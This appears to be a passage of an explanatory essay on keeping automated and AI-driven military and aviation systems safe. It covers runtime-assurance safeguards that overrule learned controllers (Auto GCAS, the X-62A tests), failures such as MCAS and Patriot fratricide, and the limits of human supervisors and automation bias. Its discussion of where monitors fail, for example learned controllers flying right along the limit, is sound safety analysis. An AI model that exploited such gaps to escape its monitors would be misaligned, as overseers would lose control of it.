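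The published results support the basic idea. *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (2025), a journal paper that uses triage as its example, reports the relationship in its title. McVay, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, reports that in the In the Moment programme, alignment predicts trust, and alignment on several attributes together predicts delegation. Kitware, describing its own product in *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, claims that its software beat baseline models in the programme's first phase and received higher trust ratings.

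None of this shows that patients would do better. A medic may trust a program because it applies their values and overlook that it misjudges injuries. *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* gives some reason to worry about this. Medical experts in the study answered a questionnaire about their values, and a program used the answers to divide patients between itself and the expert. The experts said they trusted the program's decisions about the patients assigned to it, and one explained that those decisions followed from the questionnaire. Two experts left patients with the program without checking because its explanations took too long to read.

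People can also come to trust a system more without handing over control. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) reports 392 trials in which people rated an AI system and then chose how to use it. They asked to verify its work in 59 per cent of trials, rejected its help in 29 per cent and delegated fully in 12 per cent. Even when they rated their trust as high, they kept control 79 per cent of the time. Trust ratings are therefore a poor substitute for observing what people delegate, and DARPA is right to measure delegation directly.

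The second phase of In the Moment began in April 2025. According to Kitware, it covers delegation with the human off the loop and extends the work to cybersecurity. DARPA confirmed the addition of cybersecurity in September 2025. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* gives a target of raising the share of decisions people delegate from 60 to 85 per cent. Public accounts do not yet show whether the software has reached it. The target is flawed because people with calibrated trust should delegate less when the software is unreliable, and a programme that counted only delegation would reward persuasive software as much as reliable software.

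The approach suits cyber defence better than triage in one respect, because an analyst's preferences can be turned into a setting before an attack. Suppose an analyst would isolate a computer that is 20 per cent likely to be infected, but not one that is 10 per cent likely. Under the threshold formula, this means the analyst considers a miss four to nine times as harmful as a false alarm. A hospital could use that range to set its automatic response, after asking whether its doctors agree.

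### Measuring how hard a situation is

A commander who can't trust software with every decision might still let it handle easy ones, but that requires some way to tell which ones are easy. DARPA is trying to develop one. Its *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024) invited proposals in January 2024 and aims to measure how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous weapon is to deal with it. Contractors are building software that generates many variations of a scenario at increasing levels of difficulty. ASIMOV does not build weapons or the algorithms that control them.

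The simulated funeral would presumably rate as easy, because a clear rule decides it once the drone has identified the cemetery. The case of the fighters on the roof of an apartment building would rate as hard. One way to measure difficulty would be to ask 20 experienced officers what they would do in each case. A case where 19 agreed would rate as easier than one that split them 11 to 9. But officers can agree and be wrong, and a case would still rate as easy if a shared prejudice led them to the same unjust decision.

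DARPA's *ASIMOV* defines "military operational values" as the principles, standards or qualities that people consider important and that guide military personnel. It also makes following the commander's intent a key part of the work. A weapon could score well on both while carrying out a commander's unlawful intent, so such a benchmark would need a separate test of whether the order is lawful.

The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, told DARPA (2024) that "we don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible". Seven organisations had contracts by December 2024, including Lockheed Martin and RTX's research centre. The parent companies of these two make Aegis and Phalanx, so weapon makers are helping to design a test that their own products might later have to pass. DARPA has promised to do the work in public, which gives outsiders a chance to object.

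According to The New Republic, DARPA's budget request allotted $5 million to ASIMOV, with $22 million to follow in 2025. Keller's *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* describes a two-phase, 24-month programme, which would end around December 2026 if it began when the contracts were announced. DARPA's programme page lists aims but no results, so nobody can yet use an ASIMOV score to decide what to delegate.

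### Asking ethical questions during design

Ethics-by-design methods make developers consider ethical problems while they can still change the product. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022) describes how an Australian company and its partners did this for Athena AI, a program that helps people choose targets. Its image classifier looks for civilians, protected symbols and signs of injury or surrender, and warns the operator that a person or object may not be a target.

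The team began with a former military lawyer's scenarios, which involved hard decisions and poor intelligence. Lawyers, philosophers and human-factors experts then discussed how software could help people follow the law in such cases. Their workshops produced a 70-page legal and ethical framework, which the team reviews every six months. The team also used a list of questions about data, such as what happens if the system mislabels something. The team recorded each risk in a table with an action, a deadline and the person responsible.

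Roberson and colleagues report that the scenarios shaped the product's first user interface and the rules behind it, and that the ethical risks led to additions to the AI's training. The company can trace each neural network back to its training data and test results, and operators can see the confidence level and the estimated probability of blast damage. The company left the decision to attack with a person. It also found that operators need training in when to check the program's output themselves.

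These changes are sensible, but there is little evidence that they help. The project made "improved ethical decision making" a measure of success, yet the article reports no measurement of it. The article was written partly by people from the company and from the body that worked with it on the design, and independent evaluation was still to come. Athena AI is also a poor test of the published method, because some of the method came from the Athena project.

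A better test would give two groups of officers the same simulated scenes but let only one group use Athena AI. Researchers could count wrong attacks on protected people and missed threats, and time each decision. Some scenes would need to include a civilian the classifier overlooks. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, might lead an officer to treat the lack of a warning as permission to fire.

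*An AI ethics framework for a trustworthy autonomous drone system* describes a British project to build a drone that finds wounded soldiers and measures their vital signs to help medics decide whom to treat first. DVIDS's *Cadets work with software using Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) describes software for training commanders at the US military academy at West Point. It gives cadets an ethical score for how they use autonomous weapons in tactical games, and the academy is testing it in a philosophy course. The score can prompt useful debate, but cadets could also learn to raise their scores without improving their judgement.

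### What could run in time

A modern processor can test hundreds of simple logical conditions in well under a millisecond. Even a vehicle's active protection system could therefore check the governor's prohibitions in time, provided its sensors supplied the facts quickly enough. A language model usually takes from a few tenths of a second to many seconds to answer, and longer if it reasons first, so a rocket fired from 100 metres would often arrive before the model had answered.

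| Method | When people could use it | Fast enough for a decision in milliseconds? |
|---|---|---|
| Governor's prohibitions and obligations | During the event | Yes, if the sensors have already classified the target |
| Governor's search for a weapon and release position | During the event | Only if there are few options to compare |
| Athena AI's warnings | During the event | No, because a person has to read them and decide |
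| Language model matched to a person | During slow events, or beforehand | Usually not |
| Preferences converted into fixed settings | Beforehand | Yes, because the machine only applies the setting |
| ASIMOV scores, design workshops and cadet training | Months or years beforehand | No, but they can shape the settings |

Slow methods can still influence fast systems if people use them before the system has to act. A hospital with 40 types of computer and 10 types of security alarm has 400 combinations of the two. A language model could suggest a response to each one, staff could correct the list, and the security software could look up the response during an attack. The same approach would work much worse for a weapon in a city, where people move and nobody could list every arrangement of soldiers and bystanders in advance.

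## Adding safeguards that can overrule the system as it runs

A table of responses prepared in advance may contain a wrong entry, and a learned model may give a bad answer that no test revealed. Engineers can add a simpler system that checks each action as it happens and takes control when the action is about to break a safety limit. They call this runtime assurance. Arkin's governor has a similar layout, but runtime assurance has worked best with limits that instruments can measure, such as an aircraft's height above the ground.

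### Monitor, switch and backup

In the usual design, the Simplex architecture, a complex controller does the normal work. It can be a neural network, a large conventional program or a human pilot. A monitor predicts what would happen if the controller's next command went through. If the predicted state is safe, a switch lets the command pass. Otherwise the switch sends a command from a backup controller, which does something simple such as levelling the wings. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the rule in symbols, here slightly simplified:

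u = u_des if φ(x, u_des) is in C, and u = u_b otherwise

Here x is the current state, u_des is the controller's requested command and u_b is the backup's command. φ is the predicted state one time step later, and C is the set of safe states.

The hard part is defining C. A car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour ten metres from a wall has not hit anything yet, but its brakes cannot stop it in time. A state therefore belongs in C only if the backup can still keep the system safe from there.

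This design is attractive because engineers don't have to prove anything about the complex controller. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), one approach is to verify the monitor, the switch and the backup instead, because they are small enough. Another approach doesn't verify the backup either. Before accepting a new command, a program calculates the path the backup would follow afterwards and checks that it is safe. If the check fails, the program carries out the last backup path that passed.

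*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that this second approach is safe and tests it on groups of simulated F-16s flown by neural networks. The networks occasionally gave unsafe commands, but the checks prevented collisions. Such a proof applies to a mathematical model of the aircraft, so its reliability for real aircraft depends on how accurate the model is.

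### Pulling up at the last moment

The main example in service is the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the F-16 fleet began to receive in 2014. Its software is the simple controller and can overrule the pilot, who is the complex controller. Hard turns can drain blood from a pilot's brain and cause unconsciousness, and a pilot in cloud may be unable to tell up from down. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a working aircraft into the ground.

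*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) lists the requirements for the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions. Putting the system's purpose last makes sense because pilots avoid the ground unaided on almost every flight, so a system that intervened too readily would cause trouble far more often than it prevented a crash.

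Auto GCAS combines the aircraft's position and performance with a digital map of the terrain. It repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery started now, and acts when that path would pass too close to the ground. The aircraft always recovers by rolling until its wings are level and pulling up at 5g, or five times the force of gravity.

A simplified example shows how late it can wait. Suppose an aircraft is sinking at 100 metres a second with its wings already level. After subtracting gravity, a 5g pull gives a net upward acceleration of about 40 metres a second squared. The height the aircraft loses before it stops sinking is

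v² / 2a = 100² / (2 × 40) = 125 metres

Each second of delay adds 100 metres to the height needed, so an aircraft that takes a second to roll upright must start recovering at 225 metres. Without that delay, the height needed grows with the square of the sinking speed, so doubling the speed raises it from 125 to 500 metres.

A system that only sounds a warning must do so at 325 metres or higher if the pilot takes two seconds to respond. Fighter pilots often fly lower than that on purpose, so many warnings would sound when nothing was wrong. An automatic system can interfere less because it acts faster than a person. It can wait until 125 metres plus a margin for error, by which time an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

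A warning is also useless to someone who is unconscious. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025) reports that a blackout lasts an average of 12 seconds and recovery takes another 15. An aircraft sinking at 100 metres a second would lose 2,700 metres in those 27 seconds. The US Navy's Super Hornets have had only a warning system, but the Navy will now begin to install the automatic version, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

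Fighter Sweep, a blog about military flying, describes an incident in which an instructor saw a student's F-16 diving and called for him to recover when the aircraft was at 12,320 feet. The instructor called again about two seconds later, with the aircraft at 10,800 feet and diving at 55 degrees. The student had still not responded when Auto GCAS began the recovery at 8,760 feet and 652 knots.

The latest official count of people saved is 15, from 2022. Cremedas (2022) quotes it in *Software Saves Lives* from Colonel Matthew Crowell, then the Air Force Safety Center's chief of aviation safety. Cremedas attributes the saves to 11 F-16s and three F-22s, but The Aviationist reports Air Force figures for the same year that include 12 F-16s. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, considered only one of the three F-22 incidents a definite save. Lockheed Martin's more recent figure, reported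 in JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*, is at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s saved.

These counts disagree partly because counting a save means judging what would otherwise have happened, and some pilots might have recovered by themselves. But there is little doubt when the pilot is an unconscious student in a steep dive. Even by a strict count, the system would have a good record at its one narrow job.

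### Keeping pilots willing to use it

A safeguard cannot protect anyone if its users switch it off. Hobbs and Li cite a study of pilots' trust in automatic ground-collision avoidance, in which one pilot expected that pilots would probably switch the system off after a single mistake. Engineers call an intervention a "nuisance" if it is unnecessary or comes too early. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) treats such interventions as a threat to both the pilot's work and trust in the system.

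Before the system entered service, the developers recorded 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 test flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* describes later changes to the predicted paths and height margins that were meant to widen protection and reduce unnecessary recoveries. These aims can conflict, because an extra 50 metres of margin protects against errors in the terrain map but also triggers recoveries on low flights that were safe.

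Mark Ruddell, an engineer at the Air Force Safety Center, told Cremedas that pilots had at first disliked the idea of a computer flying their aircraft but later asked when they would get the system. This fits other research that Hobbs and Li describe, in which people thought better of a system after seeing it behave as promised. The system's roll and pull are also easy for a pilot to recognise. However, people who work to promote a system may hear more praise than complaint. Cremedas mentions researchers from California State University, NASA and the Air Force who wanted more work on whether pilots would misuse the system or stop using it. Pilots might misuse it, for example, by flying lower because the software is there.

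### What Boeing did differently

An automatic override on Boeing's 737 MAX had far worse results. The aircraft's larger engines sat further forward than on older 737s, which changed how it handled when the nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor showed too steep an angle between the wing and the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

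The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, the sensor in use gave falsely high readings. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the crews lost control. The two crashes killed 346 people.

| Point of comparison | Auto GCAS | Original MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | Hitting the ground, the main cause of F-16 pilot deaths | Too steep an angle to the air, rare in airline service |
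| Evidence it needs | Position, aircraft performance and a terrain map, with checks on hardware and software | A reading from one sensor |
| When it acts | Later than an alert pilot would | When the reading passes a limit, with flaps up and autopilot off |
| What it does | One short recovery, then returns control | Pushes the nose down, and can repeat this after the pilot corrects it |
| Effect of a false activation | An unwanted climb and a sudden load on the pilot | A dive, possibly just after take-off |
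| How the pilot can stop it | An override | Cut-out switches, after which the pilot must turn a trim wheel by hand |
| What pilots knew | A simple manoeuvre that they could recognise | Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual before the first crash |

MCAS was a small program, so simplicity alone does not make a safeguard trustworthy. It was also designed for a rare event, so even infrequent sensor errors could make most of its activations false. Suppose, with invented figures, that an airliner reaches a dangerous angle on one flight in ten million, and that the sensor gives a falsely high reading on one flight in a million. Ten of every 11 activations would then be false. The override would need either much better evidence before acting or much less power over the aircraft.

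Boeing also relied on pilots to recognise a wrong activation and counter it within seconds. The crews had to do this while a faulty sensor was setting off other warnings. If an override needs a person to correct it, that person still has very little time to decide.

The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree by too much. It acts only once for each high reading, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the control column. These changes bring it closer to Auto GCAS's order of priorities, because they reduce the harm MCAS does when a sensor is wrong, even though it will sometimes fail to act as a result.

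### Two out of three

Comparing two sensors can reveal a fault, but not which sensor is wrong. MCAS can switch off when its sensors disagree, because pilots can fly the aircraft without it. A safeguard that has to keep working needs a third sensor, so that it can reject a reading that differs from the other two.

If each channel fails with probability p, and the failures are independent, a two-out-of-three vote fails with probability

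3p²(1 − p) + p³

The first term is the probability that exactly two channels fail, and the second is the probability that all three fail. If each channel fails 1 per cent of the time, the vote fails about 0.03 per cent of the time. A single channel would fail about 34 times as often.

Voting also balances missed events against false alarms. Suppose each channel misses 1 per cent of real events and gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of harmless cases.

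| Rule for acting | Real events missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two channels | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Both of two channels | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Any two of three channels | 0.03% | 0.03% |

A designer who worries much more about misses than false alarms might still prefer the "either of two" rule, which misses only a third as many events. The redesigned MCAS favours avoiding false alarms over avoiding misses.

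These figures assume that the channels fail independently. If a tenth of each channel's failures come from a shared cause that disables all three at once, the vote fails about 0.12 per cent of the time. That is four times the figure for independent failures, and a fourth or fifth identical channel would hardly reduce it. Different types of sensor, separate power supplies and software from separate teams can help more than another identical channel.

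An Airbus A320 crashed near Perpignan in France in 2008 after water froze in two of its three angle sensors. Both stuck at almost the same value, so the computers rejected the third sensor's correct reading. The crew then slowed down at low altitude to demonstrate an automatic protection that could no longer work, and all seven people aboard died.

Copies of a learned model are especially likely to fail together. If one of three identical networks mislabels an image, the other two will give it the same wrong label. Hobbs and Li also doubt that redundancy is the best remedy for AI failures, because AI can fail in unfamiliar ways.

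### What the system should fall back to

When a safeguard detects a fault in itself, it needs a safe state to enter. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) includes a requirement that a ground-collision system enter a defined safe state, alert the crew and log the fault if the fault could compromise the system's safety. Doing nothing is usually safe for such a system because a pilot is already flying the aircraft.

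A reactor needs cooling to stay safe after it shuts down. Inserting the control rods stops the chain reaction within seconds, but the radioactive material in the fuel still gives off heat, at first about 6 or 7 per cent of full power, or around 200 megawatts in a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically after the earthquake, but the tsunami then knocked out the power for cooling, and three cores melted. A design that stops the reaction is therefore incomplete if its cooling depends on one electricity supply.

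A relay that detects an internal fault can block its own output and leave the work to a backup relay, but a whole grid has no equally good option. Shutting everything down would protect the generators and lines but leave hospitals on emergency power, and restarting a dead grid can take many hours. Where they can, engineers instead plan for the grid to split into smaller areas that each balance their own supply and demand.

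A ship under missile attack has no safe state to enter. Suppose its combat system loses the equipment that reads coded replies from friendly aircraft. If the system keeps firing automatically, it may kill an allied crew, but if it stops, a missile may kill the ship's crew. The captain could choose the fallback in advance, along with the doctrine statements. The same fault might then make the system wait for approval before firing near an airliner route, but leave automatic fire active in one narrow sector where missiles are likely.

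Ships also have defences that kill nobody directly, such as decoys and jamming, and a fallback can use these while the guns are held back. These defences also carry risk, since chaff drew the Jarrett's fire towards the Missouri.

### A number that must stay above zero

A switch takes over abruptly, which can be a problem when a controller operates close to a limit much of the time. A control barrier function allows a more gradual response. It is a number h, calculated from the system's state, that is positive while the system is safe and zero at the limit. The safeguard is designed to keep h at or above zero.

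For the diving aircraft, h could be the height to spare after a full recovery:

h = y − v² / 2a

Here y is the height above the ground, v is the sink rate and a is the greatest net upward acceleration. At a height of 500 metres and a sink rate of 100 metres a second, h is 375 metres. At the same sink rate, h reaches zero at a height of 125 metres, and the recovery has to start at once.

Checking that h is positive now is not enough, because it may be falling too fast. The standard condition is therefore about its rate of change:

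dh/dt ≥ −αh

Under this condition, h can fall no faster than α times its current value. If the aircraft meets it, h stays at or above the curve h₀e^(−αt), where h₀ is its starting value, and that curve never reaches zero. In this simple model a full-strength pull keeps h constant, so the aircraft can always meet the condition unless h is already negative.

The constant α determines how early the safeguard intervenes. While the aircraft sinks steadily at 100 metres a second, h also falls by 100 metres a second. With α at 0.2 per second, the condition requires h to be at least 500 metres, so the safeguard starts to limit the dive at a height of 625 metres. With α at 1 per second, it starts at 225 metres and has to act more sharply. With a very large α, it works almost like the last-moment switch in Auto GCAS. The safeguard usually picks the command nearest to the pilot's that meets the condition,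 so the pilot keeps some control.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a version of this on the X-62A, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses for research on autonomous flight. A more realistic model of an aircraft makes the rate of change expensive to calculate, so they avoided calculating it. Their program predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it made a level 180-degree turn. It takes the smallest safety margin along that path as h, and also checks that the aircraft could complete the turn. It then mixes the pilot's command with the command for the turn, giving the turn a weight of

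λ = e^(−βh)

When h is zero, the turn's weight is 1 and the pilot's command has no effect. With β set to 1, the weight is about 0.9 when h is 0.1 and 0.05 when h is 3.

Over five flights in September 2024, a human pilot tried to break limits on height, position and g-force that a program was enforcing. For example, the program had to keep the aircraft above 18,700 feet or inside a boundary on the map. Singletary and colleagues report that it succeeded at all 14 test points. When the pilot kept trying to cross the boundary, the program turned the aircraft parallel to it and held it there.

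The tests revealed some problems despite the 100 per cent success rate. The measured g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the real controls responded in a more complicated way than the modelled ones. The aircraft bobbed up and down when the pilot pushed against a height limit, and the program began to intervene some distance before the floor. The model also left out wind. Singletary heads a company that develops this kind of software, which is another reason to want independent tests.

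### Learned controllers

These flights provide little direct evidence about supervising an AI, because a person was flying. The program works the same way wherever a command comes from, so in principle it could also supervise a neural network. Hobbs and Li consider runtime assurance the most likely near-term route to certifying neural network controllers, since engineers cannot yet prove enough about the networks themselves. But a network could behave differently from a test pilot. It might send rapidly changing commands, or it might have learned in training to fly right along the limit, where errors in the model matter most.

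In 2024 DARPA announced that AI agents had also flown the X-62A in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, with safety pilots aboard who could take over. According to AIAA's *Air Force Demonstrates Missile Evasion Using Onboard Tactical AI* (2026), test pilots have since used AI on the aircraft to evade a simulated missile. Defense Daily's *USAF Test Pilot School And Lockheed Martin Collaborate On Automatic SAM Avoidance* compares Have Remy, a missile-avoidance project on the same aircraft, to Auto GCAS.

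The comparison is fair about purpose but could mislead about design. The part of Auto GCAS that takes control is simple, and engineers can inspect it. If a learned program took control to dodge a missile, a complex program would be overruling the pilot. It would need its own simple safeguard, for instance to stop it from flying into a hillside as it dodged.

### What a monitor can measure

Other aircraft are harder to avoid than the ground, because they move and the ground is already mapped. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) developed a system that prevents both mid-air collisions and crashes into the ground, and flight-tested it successfully in 2017. AFRL later described the system as ready except that the aircraft needed a fast, encrypted data link to tell each other where they were and where they were going.

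An enemy will not supply that information, and a civilian may be unable to. A monitor that blocked attacks on harmless people would have the same weakness as Arkin's governor, because it would depend on another program to identify them. Engineers could define h as the gap between the estimated chance that a target is civilian and the highest chance they would accept. The mathematics would then guarantee that the estimate stayed below that limit, but the estimate itself could still be wrong.

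*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that most existing safeguards of this kind focus on the vehicle's own safety, such as avoiding collisions and staying on the road. Its framework also checks whether a command would still let the vehicle reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget. This is a useful advance, but a computer can calculate each of these from a map and a few measurements, while deciding who is hostile requires a different kind of evidence.

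Measurable limits can still prevent some wrong attacks without the system having to judge whether a target is hostile. Guns on warships commonly have cut-outs that stop them from firing into their own ship. A similar rule based on the Missouri's position could have stopped the Jarrett's gun from firing towards it.

A rule that blocked fire within 10 degrees on either side of the Missouri would have left about 6 per cent of the Jarrett's horizon without cover from that gun, and a real missile could have come from that direction. The rule also works only for ships and aircraft whose positions the monitor knows.

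## Giving human supervisors a job they can do

A monitor can stop a gun from firing at a ship in a known position, but it cannot determine whether an unidentified aircraft is friendly. Militaries usually leave that check to a person who sets goals for an automatic system, watches it and steps in when needed, a job called supervisory control. Patriot air defence crews had this job when their batteries shot down two allied aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

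### The Tornado and the F/A-18

On 23 March 2003 a British Tornado jet was flying back to Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery's software classed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals and would therefore threaten the battery. According to Hawley, the rules allowed the battery's crew to fire in self-defence. They fired and killed both men aboard the jet.

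The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry traced the accident to several weaknesses. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were broad because they had to cover many types from around the world, and the descending Tornado met them. The aircraft was probably not sending the coded reply that would have identified it as friendly. The battery lacked some of its communications equipment, so the crew had little outside information. They had about a minute to decide, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system.

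Commanders then tried to give people a second look before each shot. Batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. On 2 April, electromagnetic interference made a radar show a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director, who oversaw several batteries from battalion headquarters, wanted only to prepare when he gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." But the batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. As the interceptor neared the predicted position, it switched on its seeker, which found a US Navy F/A-18. The interceptor destroyed the aircraft and killed its pilot.

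The standby arrangement was meant to restore human control over firing, but it left the director no way to prepare a launcher without giving it permission to fire. Hawley thinks the director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. A crew that had rehearsed the new arrangement with a false track might have discovered the problem safely.

Two of Patriot's 11 engagements in the war (18 per cent) hit friendly aircraft. Hawley describes all 11 as ballistic missile engagements, although the software had classified the Tornado as a different kind of missile. With so few cases, the underlying rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 2 to 52 per cent. Even the lower end would be alarming for a system that operates among thousands of friendly flights.

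An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director because it believed he had enough evidence after the launch to abort the interceptor. Hawley considers this hindsight bias. The crew had fired at what the system identified as a ballistic missile, and he doubts they ever knew for certain that they had hit an F/A-18. He adds that both crews did what the Army had trained them to do.

### What the Army changed

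Hawley, who led the Army's research into the accidents, blames the organisation more than the crews. The Army had trusted the system naively, had not prepared operators to oversee it, and had not accepted that supervising an automatic system is a different job from controlling one by hand. After the 1991 Gulf War, it had also used less experienced crews and trained them less. He argues that the system is fully automatic in practice if its crew doesn't know enough to question it.

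Hawley had warned of these problems in a 1992 paper, and a senior warrant officer on the Army's investigating team told him it had predicted everything that happened. Hawley therefore has some stake in the diagnosis, but the British inquiry also criticised the training, and the Defense Science Board separately concluded that Patriot had too much autonomy.

The Army accepted that the system could be wrong, added oversight to the firing decision, included incidents like those of 2003 in training, and taught operators how to question the system's identifications. But in 2017 Hawley wrote that courses were still not much longer and that soldiers still moved to other jobs before becoming proficient. Similar mistakes continued in operational tests, especially when events departed from the script.

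The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, responded to the second accident by withdrawing the batteries' authority to fire even in self-defence. Each shot needed the Air Force's specific approval, and a ballistic missile often arrives before that can be given. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the war. Too much automatic fire had endangered the soldiers Patriot was protecting, and now they might have no defence at all. No more ballistic missiles came, so the effect of the restriction was never tested.

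### Why supervisors miss things

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane asked how to keep a crew alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People are bad at this kind of work. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance During Prolonged Visual Search*, Mackworth (1948) had people watch a pointer move around a blank dial in regular steps and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 15 per cent of them in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that. His volunteers had a dozen to find every half-hour, whereas a Patriot crew might wait weeks for one dangerous misidentification.

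Automation bias affects even people who are busy and alert, so boredom is only part of the problem. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave 80 students a simulated flight task with gauges to monitor. Some also had a computer that usually warned them of important events. When the computer failed to warn them, they responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those who had only the gauges. Both groups could see the gauges, which were accurate, so the difference came from relying on the warnings.

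Professional knowledge reduces this problem but does not remove it. Rosbach and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, asked 28 trained experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in images. The AI's advice improved their overall performance, but in 7 per cent of cases a wrong suggestion led them to abandon a good first estimate. Time pressure did not make this more common, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, studied 44 doctors who each had 20 hours of training in AI. Those shown only correct advice scored about 85 per cent on written cases, compared with about 73 per cent for those shown advice with deliberate errors in half the cases.

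Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) ran the largest test with a military theme, which they reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. Each person made a first choice, then in most versions saw advice from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew the most. People's choices also depended on how difficult the task was and whether the adviser was described as highly tested.

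The volunteers were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the effects may differ in size for trained crews. The pattern still suggests that a short introductory course may leave soldiers easier to mislead than complete novices if it teaches them what an AI system can do without letting them see it fail.

Supervisors also lose situation awareness, their sense of the overall picture. Someone who aims a weapon by hand has to know where the friendly aircraft are and what each switch does. A supervisor can go for hours without using that knowledge, then need all of it within a minute. Hawley adds that automation can give supervisors more to watch, because a more complex system has more components with their own status indicators.

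People can also trust a system too little. Hawley warns that operators who insist on checking everything may be overwhelmed in a large ballistic missile attack, when the automatic mode is most useful. In laboratory studies, some drivers and doctors hesitate over good advice. Such cases rarely appear in accident reports, because failing to use a system leaves less evidence than misusing it. Calibrated trust therefore has to include knowing when not to intervene. Pilots learned to trust automatic ground-collision avoidance partly because they could recognise its one simple manoeuvre, but missile battery crews have few comparable chances to learn.

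### Misreading correct data

A person was in the loop and the sensors were largely accurate when the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in July 1988, killing 290 people. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's official investigation compared the crew's accounts with the ship's recordings. Shortly before the crew fired, the airliner was climbing through about 12,000 feet at 380 knots, but people in the ship's combat centre reported that it was descending through 7,800 feet at 445 knots.

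An operator also reported a military identification code. He had probably left his equipment aimed at the airport from which Flight 655 had taken off, so that it picked up a reply from a military aircraft there. The ship was fighting small Iranian boats, and its crew thought an Iranian fighter might join the attack. Investigators concluded that the crew had interpreted what they saw to fit the attack they expected. The displays made this mistake easier to make because the large screens did not show altitude. To tell whether an aircraft was climbing, someone had to compare successive numbers on a smaller display.

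This doesn't mean the computer should have made the decision. Measuring an aircraft's height and speed correctly does not identify it, and a badly written firing rule could have covered the airliner too. But adding a person doesn't guarantee that a wrong shot will be prevented when that person is frightened, busy and expecting an enemy.

The crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg made a similar mistake in the Red Sea in December 2024. They fired two missiles at two American F/A-18s returning to their aircraft carrier, hitting one and narrowly missing the other. They had mistaken the jets for anti-ship missiles like those Houthi forces had been firing at the fleet. Both men in the jet that was hit ejected before impact.

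Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that Navy investigators blamed an "expectation and false belief" that two systems for recognising friendly aircraft were working. One exchanged coded identification signals, and the other was a data link that shared positions among ships and aircraft. The link had been down for about three hours earlier that evening. The crew thought all friendly aircraft had landed, so they labelled the two still in the air as unknown.

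The people on watch did not know that the identification system was faulty, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage to let a helicopter land, and a radar aircraft overhead had equipment problems. Some of the identification faults came from software used across the fleet. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting problems in its Aegis combat systems.

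Investigators still held the ship's captain responsible, because the information he had, taken together, was enough to know not to fire. They also found that his team could not help him regain an accurate picture of the situation. The Navy's statement, quoted by Janes, lists too little joint training and a "lack of forceful backup" among the causes. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the 45 days before the accident with the rest of its strike group. The case is evidence that faulty automated information and a poorly prepared crew can make each other worse, though the captain decided to shoot.

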